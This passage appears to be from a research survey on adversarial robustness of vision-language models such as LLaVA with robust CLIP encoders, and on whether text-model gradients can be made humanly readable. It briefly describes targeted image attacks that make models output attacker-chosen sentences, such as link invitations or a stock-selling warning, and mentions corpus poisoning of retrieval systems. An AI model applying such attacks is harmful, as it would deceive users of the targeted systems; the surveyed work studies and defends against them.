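Robust encoders also stopped targeted attacks, which try to make the model output the attacker's exact sentence, such as an invitation to visit a link. All 150 attempts succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, but none succeeded with either encoder trained at 4/255.

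POPE, in the last column, is the usual test of hallucination. It asks whether a named object is in the image, and half of the questions name an absent one. The score combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of present objects that get a "yes":

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that always answered "yes" would score 66.7 on the table's scale, so the drop from 84.5 to 76.3 is almost half of the distance to that baseline. For both methods, the score fell further when training allowed larger perturbations. One would expect the opposite if more robust features gave the language model a more human view of the scene. *Robust CLIP* reports less hallucination with FARE, but only compared with TeCoA.

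POPE also penalises models both for reporting objects that are absent and for missing objects that are present, though only the first is a hallucination in the ordinary sense. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows a park scene in which models with FARE and TeCoA encoders reported a bench that was not there, and a street scene in which they missed two traffic lights. The score may not distinguish other kinds of error either. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided hallucinations into ten categories and found that encoders trained in different ways have different characteristic errors.

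Lower image resolution explains little of the drop, though it has been suggested as a cause of the missed objects. The FARE and TeCoA encoders take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while LLaVA-1.5 normally uses 336 by 336. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained FARE at the higher resolution, and it still scored 77.1 on POPE, compared with 86.4 for ordinary CLIP.

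### Training the model around a robust encoder

Swapping in a new encoder limits how much adversarial training it can have, because it must imitate the old one. The alternative is to choose a more robust encoder and train the projection and language model to use it. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust-LLaVA* with two large encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data and then on ImageNet. The larger one has a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder.

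Under attacks of 4/255, the model with the larger encoder scored 76.6 for its captions on MS-COCO, compared with 35.1 for FARE and 3.6 for ordinary CLIP. On unaltered photographs it scored 110.4, below FARE's 117.3 and CLIP's 126.5. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are present, it scored 82.9, above FARE's 77.7 but below CLIP's 86.3. So a model whose captions match human ones less well can still be more accurate about which objects are in an image.

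In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues trained CLIP adversarially from the start, on over five billion samples drawn from a web collection of captioned images. They used the resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, to build two kinds of model. ΔLLaVA had LLaVA's ordinary training, and Δ²LLaVA also had adversarial instruction tuning, which uses LLaVA's own loss and trains the model on images altered to make it predict the wrong next token.

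The attacks in this table again have a limit of 4/255.

| Model | Captions | Captions, attacked | Questions | Questions, attacked | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 85.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 77.8 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 84.8 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 84.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 83.0 |

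ΔLLaVA keeps most of its caption score under attack and nearly matches ordinary LLaVA when there is no attack. It leads on clean questions in one comparison, probably because the CLIP encoder there took smaller images. With both encoders at the same resolution, ΔLLaVA scored 75.9% and the ordinary model 76.6%. ΔCLIP is also about twice the size of the encoder it replaces, and it was trained on more images and a mix of web and machine-written captions. The results show that a very robust model can be about as useful as an ordinary one, but they don't isolate the effect of robustness.

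The separate parts of POPE suggest a side effect of adversarial instruction tuning. In one part the absent objects are chosen at random. In another they are things that often appear alongside what is in the picture, which is harder for a model that guesses from context. ΔLLaVA scored 2.9 points lower on the second part than on the first, and the two Δ²LLaVA models scored 4.2 and 5.1 points lower. The gap also grew in Malik, Naseer and Khan's results, from 4.4 to 5.7 points after this kind of tuning. It was 2.8 points for ordinary CLIP. When training images are often misleading, guessing what usually belongs in a scene may help, and the language model may learn to do it more, though neither team tested this.

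### Mapping robust features into CLIP's space

Training a vision-language model around every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik, Naseer and Khan developed a quick test of which encoders are worth the effort. It asks whether a robust encoder $\phi_r$ organises images by meaning in a way that CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$ would recognise. A matrix $W$ maps the robust features into CLIP's space, and training on ImageNet photographs adjusts only $W$:

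$$\min_W\;\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

A linear map can rotate or stretch a space and discard directions from it, but it can't recover distinctions the robust encoder has lost. After the mapping, one can classify images by matching their features to class captions, as CLIP does, including images from datasets not used to fit $W$.

The encoders trained on web-scale data transferred much better than those trained on ImageNet alone. In an earlier version of the test, *Robust-LLaVA* reported robust accuracy of 40% to 85% across six datasets for the web-scale encoders under a weak attack of 1/255. Two smaller encoders trained only on ImageNet stayed below 60% on every dataset.

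This score combines two properties, since an encoder must both organise images much as CLIP does and resist attack to do well. The web-scale encoders also had an advantage, because CLIP's text encoder supplied the targets for their adversarial training. Because the score uses CLIP as its standard, a high score is only indirect evidence that an encoder organises images as people do.

However, the ranking holds in the full models. This table gives results from Malik, Naseer and Khan for LLaVA with seven encoders. The attack is the strongest they used, at 8/255. AdvXL is a family of encoders adversarially trained on web images and captions. TextVQA asks questions that require reading text in a photograph.

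| Encoder | Data for adversarial training | Captions | Captions, attacked | TextVQA | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | None | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE-L | ImageNet | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H | Web, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXL-G | Web, then ImageNet | 108.4 | 45.3 | 22.6% | 9.4% |
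| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

### Separating robustness from data

AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are the same size and had the same kind of web-scale adversarial training. The main difference is that AdvXL-H then had further adversarial training on ImageNet. That step halved its accuracy on questions about text, from 42.3% to 21.0%, and made it less robust. Much of the damage that people attribute to robust training may therefore come from training on a narrow set of photographs with class labels. FARE's fine-tuning also used only ImageNet, but without the labels.

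The other useful pair is CLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-L, which have the same architecture. On clean images, the robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, averaged 96.1 across two captioning datasets, against 100.3 for CLIP-L. It averaged 51.9% against 54.5% across four sets of questions, and scored 83.4 against 86.4 on POPE. So robustness seems to lower scores a little on ordinary photographs, even when the adversarial training data are plentiful. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on a different and probably larger collection, which could make the drop look smaller than it is.

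Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that training on images with captions matters more than scale alone, but their comparison can't establish this because the caption-free encoder in the table, ViT-B/16, is also the smallest and saw far fewer images. None of the encoders was adversarially trained on a web-scale collection without captions. A proper test of robustness would train one encoder twice on the same images and captions, once with adversarial attacks and once without, and build the same vision-language model around each.

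### What reaches the language model

Some effects of robust training remain after the projection. Malik, Naseer and Khan compared the projected features of clean photographs with those of the same photographs after an attack. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with their best robust model. With the robust model, the language model therefore receives nearly the same features for two photographs that look the same to a person.

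The gradient may also stay readable after passing through the whole model. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran targeted attacks meant to make each model output a warning to sell stocks. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the changes to the photographs for Δ²LLaVA contained parts of that sentence as visible writing, although the attack was not designed to produce letters. Pictures made with Ganz and Elad's robust CLIP had also contained written parts of captions, but here the gradient had to pass back through a language model as well. The evidence is a handful of examples that the researchers judged by eye.

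A language model given both robust and ordinary image features doesn't seem to rely on the robust ones, though. *Robust-LLaVA* trained a version with two encoders, its large robust one and ordinary CLIP. On unaltered images, this version averaged 85.5 over two captioning datasets and TextVQA, the same as with CLIP alone. Under attack, its caption score on MS-COCO fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone under the same attack. The model had evidently learned to rely on CLIP's fragile features.

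Robust features also work poorly under some ordinary changes to a photograph. As simulated fog went from its mildest to its most severe level, the caption score fell by 14% with CLIP, 57% with the *Robust-LLaVA* encoder and 84% with FARE. Reduced contrast caused a drop of 31% with CLIP and over 90% with both robust encoders. The *Robust-LLaVA* encoder held up better than CLIP against random noise and JPEG compression, which resemble adversarial changes more closely. Human vision is probably much more consistent across these types of change.

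### Comparisons with people

None of these studies tests whether a vision-language model with a robust encoder judges similarity as people do, or whether it makes mistakes that people would make. For the caption and question-answering scores, people supplied only the reference answers. Those scores measure how often a model gives an acceptable answer about an ordinary photograph, and models with robust encoders mostly do slightly or much worse. In *Double Visual Defense*, people judged only whether targeted attacks had succeeded.

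The mistakes models make under attack might be worth studying. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, attacked a photograph of a construction crane. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP described a man in camouflage on a lawn mower, while the versions with FARE and TeCoA both described a giraffe, which is wrong but tall and thin like a crane. With their own encoder, trained with a caption-matching loss added to FARE's, the model answered correctly. One photograph is too little evidence for a conclusion, but people could rate how understandable such errors are across many images.

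*Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024) already tests similarity judgments by giving forced-choice questions to general multimodal models, including some built on language models. Running its image questions on LLaVA with ordinary and robust versions of the same encoder would show whether the gains that Croce and colleagues measured in the embeddings also appear in LLaVA's answers.

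## Whether a meaningful gradient can be defined for text

A pixel value or an air pressure can change by a tiny amount, and the result is still an image or a sound. People can therefore look at a vision network's gradient or listen to a speech network's metamers. In written language, "good" can become "bad" or "goof", but it can't change by less than a character. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that readers can see any altered word or character, so text has no real counterpart to an imperceptible change of pixels. Language models still have gradients, and many attacks rely on them, but it is difficult to put these gradients into a form that a person could recognise as sensible or not.

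### From a token to a vector

A language model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so one can compute the gradient $g$ of a chosen output with respect to a token's vector. A pixel gradient can be displayed as a picture, but $g$ has the same format as a token vector, which people can't read. They can only look for a word whose vector resembles $g$, and usually there is none.

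Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, measured how far the vectors found by this kind of search are from real words. They followed the gradient in a small network trained on image captions to find input vectors that strongly activated a given neuron. The average cosine between an optimised vector and the nearest real word was 0.24, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Replacing each vector with its nearest word gave phrases that activated the neurons less strongly than phrases found by searching the captions.

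### Scoring a swap

The gradient becomes easier to interpret if one considers only moves that end at real words. Replacing word $w$ with word $v$ moves the input vector by $e_v-e_w$, where $e_v$ and $e_w$ are the two words' embeddings. If $f$ is the chosen output and $g$ its gradient at $e_w$, the output changes by roughly

$$(e_v-e_w)\cdot g$$

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this estimate to attack text classifiers by changing single characters. Scoring every possible swap takes one run of the model and one gradient computation, which is much less work than trying each swap. One can then display the gradient as a ranked list of replacements for each position in the text.

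Suppose a sentiment model's input is "The film was good", and $f$ is the model's score for the label "negative". In this toy example, each word has a two-dimensional embedding. The embedding of "good" is $(1, 0)$, and the gradient of $f$ at that point is $g=(-2, 1)$.

| Replacement | Embedding | Move from "good" | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| bad | (−0.8, 0.1) | (−1.8, 0.1) | 3.7 |
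| table | (0, 1.5) | (−1, 1.5) | 3.5 |

The antonym comes first, as a person would expect, but "table" scores almost as high, even though "The film was table" doesn't express a negative opinion.

The high score for "table" could have two causes. The model might really respond to "table" as if it were a negative word, which would be a mismatch with people. Or the estimate might be wrong about the model. A fuller expansion shows how:

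$$f(e_v)-f(e_w)=(e_v-e_w)\cdot g+\tfrac12\,(e_v-e_w)^{\top}H\,(e_v-e_w)+\dots$$

Here $H$ describes how the gradient changes from place to place, and the term containing it grows with the square of the distance. That term is small when a pixel changes by 1/255, but swapping one word for another covers a larger distance, so the terms that the score leaves out may be larger than the score.

Measurements suggest that the estimate is often wrong. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), a study of attacks on text-retrieval systems, the top-scoring word was the best swap only 9% of the time, and the best swap was among the ten highest-scoring words 58% of the time.

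*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the score on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The targets were latents, which are directions in the model's hidden activations, learned by a separate network, that ideally stand for one concept each. Among top-ranked swaps, those with better ranks were hardly more likely to increase a latent's activation, but the largest increases came disproportionately from the best-ranked swaps. The score also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It therefore carries some information about the model, but a strange word at the top of the ranking is weak evidence that the model behaves strangely until someone has tried the swap.

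### The same model in different coordinates

One could also use the cosine between $g$ and $e_v-e_w$ to find which word the gradient points towards. This is closer to checking what a pixel gradient resembles. However, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Replace every embedding $e_v$ with $Ae_v$, and add a step right after the lookup that multiplies by $A^{-1}$. The later layers receive exactly the same numbers as before, so the model gives the same output for every text. By the chain rule, the gradient at the new embeddings is $A^{-\top}g$, and the swap scores stay the same:

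$$(Ae_v-Ae_w)\cdot(A^{-\top}g)=(e_v-e_w)^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}g=(e_v-e_w)\cdot g$$

Cosines also depend on the lengths of the vectors, which do change. In the toy example, if $A$ halves the second coordinate of every embedding, the gradient becomes $(-2, 2)$.

| Replacement | Swap score, before and after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| bad | 3.7 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
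| table | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The gradient previously pointed most nearly towards "bad" and now points exactly towards "fine", although the model's behaviour has not changed.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that rewriting a network without changing what it computes leaves its input gradients the same but can change the gradients at its internal activations. Pixel gradients are unaffected because pixels are the input itself. The input to a language model is the identity of a token, so the token's embedding is already an internal activation, and its gradient can change when the network is rewritten.

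Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the same point more abstractly. A gradient measures displacements and belongs to a different space from them, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Yao et al. prove that no rule can turn one into the other consistently under every change of coordinates. One first has to choose an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Displaying a pixel gradient as a picture also assumes an inner product, in which every colour value counts equally, but that convention comes from cameras and screens and is the same for every network.

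*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested such changes on two small image networks. The networks' predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden activations moved by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. Roughly one or two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. Word embeddings can be changed in the same way. According to *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019), two sets of embeddings can fit the training data equally well but get different results on tests that use cosines. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosines are not unique in some simple linear models and depend on the penalty used in training in others.

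A reasonable objection is that training produces one particular table, which nobody then multiplies by an arbitrary matrix, so its angles may well reflect something about language. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the angles are then a fact about one training run. To attribute them to anything more general, researchers would have to show that they stay stable when training starts from different random numbers.

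### What "off-manifold" could mean for text

Srinivas and colleagues attribute readable image gradients to a robust network's insensitivity to changes that lead off the manifold, the smooth surface on which natural images lie. Texts of a given length are a finite set of isolated points rather than a surface, and almost no point near a token's vector corresponds to a word. Since no small step leads from one text to another, every direction is off-manifold. The off-manifold share of the gradient, which Srinivas and colleagues measured for images, would therefore be 100% for every language model, robust or not.

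The gradient also depends on how the model behaves between token vectors, at points that no text produces. Two networks could therefore give identical outputs for every possible text and still have different gradients. So a model's responses to text don't fully determine even the swap score, which stays the same under a change of coordinates. Digital images have gaps too, since colour values come in steps, but the steps are so small that the outputs for real images nearly determine the gradient.

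Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the word "manifold" more loosely, for the small set of fluent texts among all possible strings of tokens. In that sense "The film was bad" is on the manifold and "The film was table" is off it. This suggests a version of the image measurement that needs no gradient:

$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{nonsense swaps}}\big[(f(x')-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{fluent swaps}}\big[(f(x')-f(x))^2\big]}$$

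Here $x'$ is the text $x$ with one word replaced. If the off-manifold account carries over to text, adversarial training should lower $R$ while accuracy stays about the same. To test this, researchers would have to sort the swaps into fluent and nonsensical ones, perhaps with a language model and people checking a sample. It's also less clear for text than for images that a good model should ignore nonsense, since a reader who sees "The film was table" notices that something is wrong.

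### Marking words and replacing them

A simpler approach scores each word's importance and ignores direction. The length of the gradient at each token is an obvious choice, but it depends on the coordinates used for the embedding space. The dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient, $e_w\cdot g$, stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. But adding a constant vector to every embedding and subtracting it after the lookup still changes the product, so it depends on an arbitrary zero point.

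Removing a word and measuring the effect avoids both problems. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) measured how much each removal changed the probabilities of continuations from a small model trained on children's stories. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the full stop scored 14.80, "Tom" 7.65 and "played" 2.13.

People can judge importance scores by marking the words they consider important, as in studies of attribution in text classifiers. Hardly anyone would mark the full stop, but the model is probably right to respond to it, since without it the next word could continue the same sentence. The question people are asked therefore has to match what the output measures. Asking them what a sentence is about would make this model look stranger than it is. Importance scores also lose much of what makes an image gradient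 interesting, because highlighting "good" doesn't show whether replacing it with "bad" or "table" would raise the score for a negative review.

The best single swap keeps this information, and one can find it without any gradient by trying every replacement:

$$(i^*,v^*)=\arg\max_{i,\,v}\; f(x_{i\to v})-f(x)$$

where $x_{i\to v}$ is the text with word $v$ at position $i$. This definition depends only on the model's outputs for real strings of words, so neither the choice of coordinates nor the gaps between token vectors can affect it. For ten positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it takes about half a million runs of the model per text. Using the swap score to choose a few hundred candidates would be far cheaper, but would miss some of the best swaps.

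To judge the result, people could read the text before and after the swap and say which version sounds more like a negative review. Gaziv and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs, which they altered using a network's gradient before asking people what they saw. Asking people for their own best swap and counting matches would be a mistake, because "awful" may work as well as "bad". *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) makes the same point about images, noting that there are countless equally good directions for making an image look more like a given class.

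Of the definitions considered here, the best single-word swap is probably the closest to a readable image gradient. Its main weakness is that many changes of meaning involve more than one word. For example, turning praise into sarcasm may require rewriting the whole sentence.

### What optimised texts look like

Making many swaps in a row produces an optimised text, the counterpart of an image made by following a gradient from noise. Poerner and colleagues produced such texts by giving each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, adjusting the probabilities by gradient ascent and gradually concentrating them on a single word. The resulting phrases activated neurons more strongly than any they found in the captions.

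| Best phrase found in captions | Optimised phrase |
|---|---|
| pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |
| a giraffe looks to its (10.64) | fest stares stares to their (13.22) |

A text can be informative without being fluent. None of the optimised phrases is grammatical, but it is easy to tell what the first two are about. The second phrase, which belongs to a neuron that predicts the word "race", covers both horses and motorcycles, while the caption mentions only horses.

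Larger models give less tidy results. Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token texts that would make Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, predict a chosen word as strongly as possible. The texts could not contain the word "dog" when that was the target. They penalised texts to which the model assigned low probability, and varied the strength of the penalty. One fairly fluent result for "dog", "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", made the word about 2.6 times as probable as the next candidate. The strongest result began "canine reading Bh triv" and continued with stray punctuation. Apart from "canine", which is related to "dog", it is meaningless to a reader.

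*ContextBench* (2025) treats the fluency problem as a challenge specific to language. The problem makes readability hard to interpret, because a penalty for improbable text can make the result readable whatever the target is, much as a smoothness penalty can for images. Such penalties don't always help, though. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them an author, to score optimised texts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern). Adding a fluency penalty to a standard gradient-guided search made no significant difference to the ratings. The team's own method, which starts from texts to which the model assigns high probability and runs several separate searches, raised ratings significantly. Without the penalty, texts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65.

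The model and the latents were the same for every method, so the differences in readability came from the search. Chance also affected the results. When the team repeated the standard search from the same starting text, the final activations typically spread over a fifth of the highest value found in a large text collection. An unreadable text may just result from a failed search. The raters had seen an explanation of each latent and examples of text that activated it, so their scores measure whether people can recognise a pattern they already know.

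All the optimised texts above come from ordinary models. A fair test of adversarial training would run the same search, with the same budget and many starting points, on an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same model. People who don't know the target would then say what each text is about.

### "Textual gradients" are written critiques

Some methods for improving prompts use the term "textual gradient" for written advice from a language model. The model reads a prompt, the answer it produced and the correct answer, then suggests how to improve the prompt. The advice is easy to read because it is ordinary prose, but it is not computed by differentiation and does not measure how sensitive the model is to its input.

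In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advice works like a gradient. If it did, feedback based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. They trained prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, using either correct or deliberately wrong answers. The wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three. Half of the comparisons used 30 runs per setting, which gave each about a four-in-five chance of detecting a large loss. The other half used only five runs per setting and would usually have missed one. They think the most likely explanation is that the advice mostly improves the format and general instructions and seldom draws on particular questions.

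### Directions in hidden layers and recovered texts

Hidden layers offer another way to give a gradient a human meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for the concept male–female. If the difference between the two word vectors is parallel across all such pairs, the concept has a direction.

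A language model multiplies a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far by a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

Replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma+\beta$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, where $\beta$ is any constant vector, leaves all probabilities unchanged. Angles between concepts therefore have no fixed meaning here either. Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product so that concepts that can vary separately, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. They estimate it from the model's output word vectors, and their experiments with LLaMA-2 support the choice. Yao and colleagues cite the counterargument that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly at right angles anyway, so finding such angles is not strong evidence that a model has learned the concepts.

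Concept directions can be combined with gradients without an inner product. If $u$ is the change in a hidden vector that makes a text more female and $g_h$ is the gradient at that layer, then $u\cdot g_h$ is the rate at which the output changes along that concept. Like the swap score, this rate is the same in all coordinates. It describes the gradient in terms of a named concept, and people could check the name by adding $u$ to the hidden vector and reading what the model writes. But researchers have to choose the concepts in advance, so this method won't reveal when a model is most sensitive to something without a name.

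*Backward Lens* (2024) avoids choosing concepts by projecting a language model's gradients into its vocabulary, which produces a readable list of words. But gradients and output word vectors are both linear functions of hidden vectors, so comparing them again requires an inner product, and the list could change with the coordinates used for the hidden layer.

Inversion uses the gradient only to find a text whose embedding matches that of a given text. People can compare the meanings of the two texts directly, but inversion doesn't measure sensitivity, because the recovered text shows what the embedding contains and not which changes would move it most. If a trained decoder writes the recovered text, some of the fluent wording may come from the decoder. Experiments with adversarially trained text encoders have used inversion to test alignment.

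### Texts that a model treats as the same

For language models, the nearest equivalent of metamers is a pair of prompts that lead to the same continuations. Melamed and colleagues took a natural prompt $p^*$, sampled $n$ continuations $d_1,\dots,d_n$ from the model and searched for another prompt $p$ that made

$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(d_i\mid p^*)-\log P(d_i\mid p)\Big]$$

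small. If this is zero for all possible continuations, the model treats the prompts as the same. The definition involves only the model's outputs, so a change of coordinates cannot affect it.

For "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed", the search on the children's-story model produced a string beginning "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete visor beamed". Only some of these words have an obvious connection with the original. Across this model and 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, the optimised prompts consisted mostly of nouns and punctuation. They contained more tokens that were rare in the training data than the natural prompts did, at least for the two models whose data the team could examine. In both optimised and natural prompts, one token usually had far more influence than the rest.

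These pairs are much looser matches than the metamers of speech networks. The search stopped once the measure fell to 5, and the team kept prompts that scored up to 10. With natural logarithms, a score of 5 means that a typical continuation is about 150 times less probable after the optimised prompt, though the difference per token may be small if the continuation is long. The match also doesn't extend to the model's internal activations. A simple classifier using only a few activations could usually distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones. In the instruction-tuned models, predictions read from the middle layers also differed between the two prompts and became similar again only in the last few layers.

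People could judge the pairs by reading an optimised prompt and choosing which of two natural prompts it was meant to match. This test could compare ordinary and robust models if the search found equally close matches for both. Otherwise, a robust model might seem more human-like only because its optimised prompts matched the natural ones less closely.

### Testing models on sentences they disagree about

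Golan and colleagues compare language models with people using a method that needs neither a gradient nor an imperceptible change. They look for pairs of sentences where one model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence and another model assigns a higher probability to the second. At least one of the models must then differ from human judgment, and asking people which sentence is more probable shows which.

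They compared nine models, from simple tables of word frequencies to transformers such as GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. One hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. On randomly chosen sentences from the website Reddit, all nine models predicted people's choices about equally well. To separate them, the team started from a natural sentence $n$ and replaced words one at a time to solve

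$$\min_s\;\log P_1(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log P_2(s)\ge\log P_2(n)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities that two models assign. The new sentence $s$ becomes as improbable as possible for one model while remaining at least as probable as the original for the other. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", lowering the probability under GPT-2 gave "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Lowering it under ELECTRA gave "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which most readers would find more natural.

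GPT-2 agreed with people best overall, and the word-frequency tables did worst. But even GPT-2 made errors that no person made. It assigned a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", while all ten people who saw the pair chose the second. For every model, people usually preferred a natural sentence to an altered version that the model rated at least as probable. So even for the best of the nine models, some strings of words are improbable to people but not to the model.

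None of these models had adversarial training, and all are small by current standards. The same design would still work for comparing an ordinary and a robust version of one text model. Classifiers could be tested on which of two reviews is more negative, and Golan and colleagues suggest extending the method to sentiment models. Such a test could show whether adversarial training had moved a model's judgments towards people's, even without an agreed definition of a readable gradient for text.

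## Adversarially trained text encoders and recovering text from its embedding

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a text counterpart to the readable gradients of robust image networks. Because a text encoder's gradient can't be read directly, they used it to search for text that people could read. They first trained CLIP's text encoder to resist misspellings, using a method called Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning (LEAF). They then tried to recover captions from its embeddings and from those of the ordinary encoder.

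### One changed character

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. LEAF's threat model allows a distance of one. Most readers can still understand a text with a single typo, whereas replacing a word often changes what a sentence means. The team avoided word-level attacks for this reason, citing one that changed the meaning in 56.5% of cases, according to its designers.

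A one-character edit can change a caption's meaning. Unrestricted attacks turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the image generator Stable Diffusion correctly drew what the new captions described. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore added a rule from earlier work that an edit must not create a new English word. Their algorithm counts the dictionary words in the caption and accepts an edit only if the count falls, so the edit has to break a word, as in "!rizzly" for "grizzly". It still accepts a few real words that the dictionary lacks, such as "grads" for "grass".

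A typo that looks small to a reader can be a large change for the encoder, because it often replaces one familiar token with several unusual ones.

### Finding the worst typo

The loss is FARE's, with a misspelt caption in place of an altered image:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{S'\in\,\mathcal N(S_i)}\;\big\|f_{\text{orig}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S')\big\|_2^2$$

Here $S_i$ is a caption, $\mathcal N(S_i)$ is the set of allowed misspellings, $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original text encoder and $f_\theta$ is the new one. As with FARE, the new encoder can replace the old one in existing systems.

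A single edit to a caption of $m$ characters can replace any of the $m$ characters or insert a new one in any of the $m+1$ gaps, which gives $2m+1$ possible places. Trying every character in every place would be slow, so LEAF searches in two steps. It first tries a space in each of 50 random places and keeps the place where the loss is highest. It then tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. On a small CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough attack called Charmer. Robust accuracy was almost the same after training with either attack, at 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with Charmer.

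Neither step uses a gradient, unlike the attacks in adversarial training on images. LEAF constrains the encoder's outputs only for actual character strings, but a text encoder's gradient also depends on its behaviour between token vectors. The loss doesn't guarantee a more useful gradient, so better inversion would be a real finding.

### What the training gained and cost

The main test used AG-News, a collection of news items on four topics. CLIP classified each item by comparing its embedding with those of four images, one per topic. The attack could make any single-character edit, including one that created a new word. The results below are for CLIP ViT-L/14 with a FARE image encoder.

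| Text encoder | News | News, attacked | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.7% | 44.5% | 74.7% |
| Trained on random typos | 78.2% | 54.4% | 74.7% |
| LEAF | 78.0% | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| LEAF without the new-word rule | 78.2% | 66.3% | 65.5% |

LEAF raised robust accuracy by almost 19 points and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered news. Random typos accounted for more than half of this gain, but random changes gave little protection in the speech networks of Feather and colleagues. This may be because even a random typo is a large change for a text encoder.

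The text encoder affects ImageNet accuracy because it embeds the class captions. Without the new-word rule, training teaches the encoder to treat "beer" like "bear". Across ten ImageNet classes, stronger training of this kind pushed the captions' embeddings closer together. Allowing two unrestricted edits lowered ImageNet accuracy further, to 53.3%.

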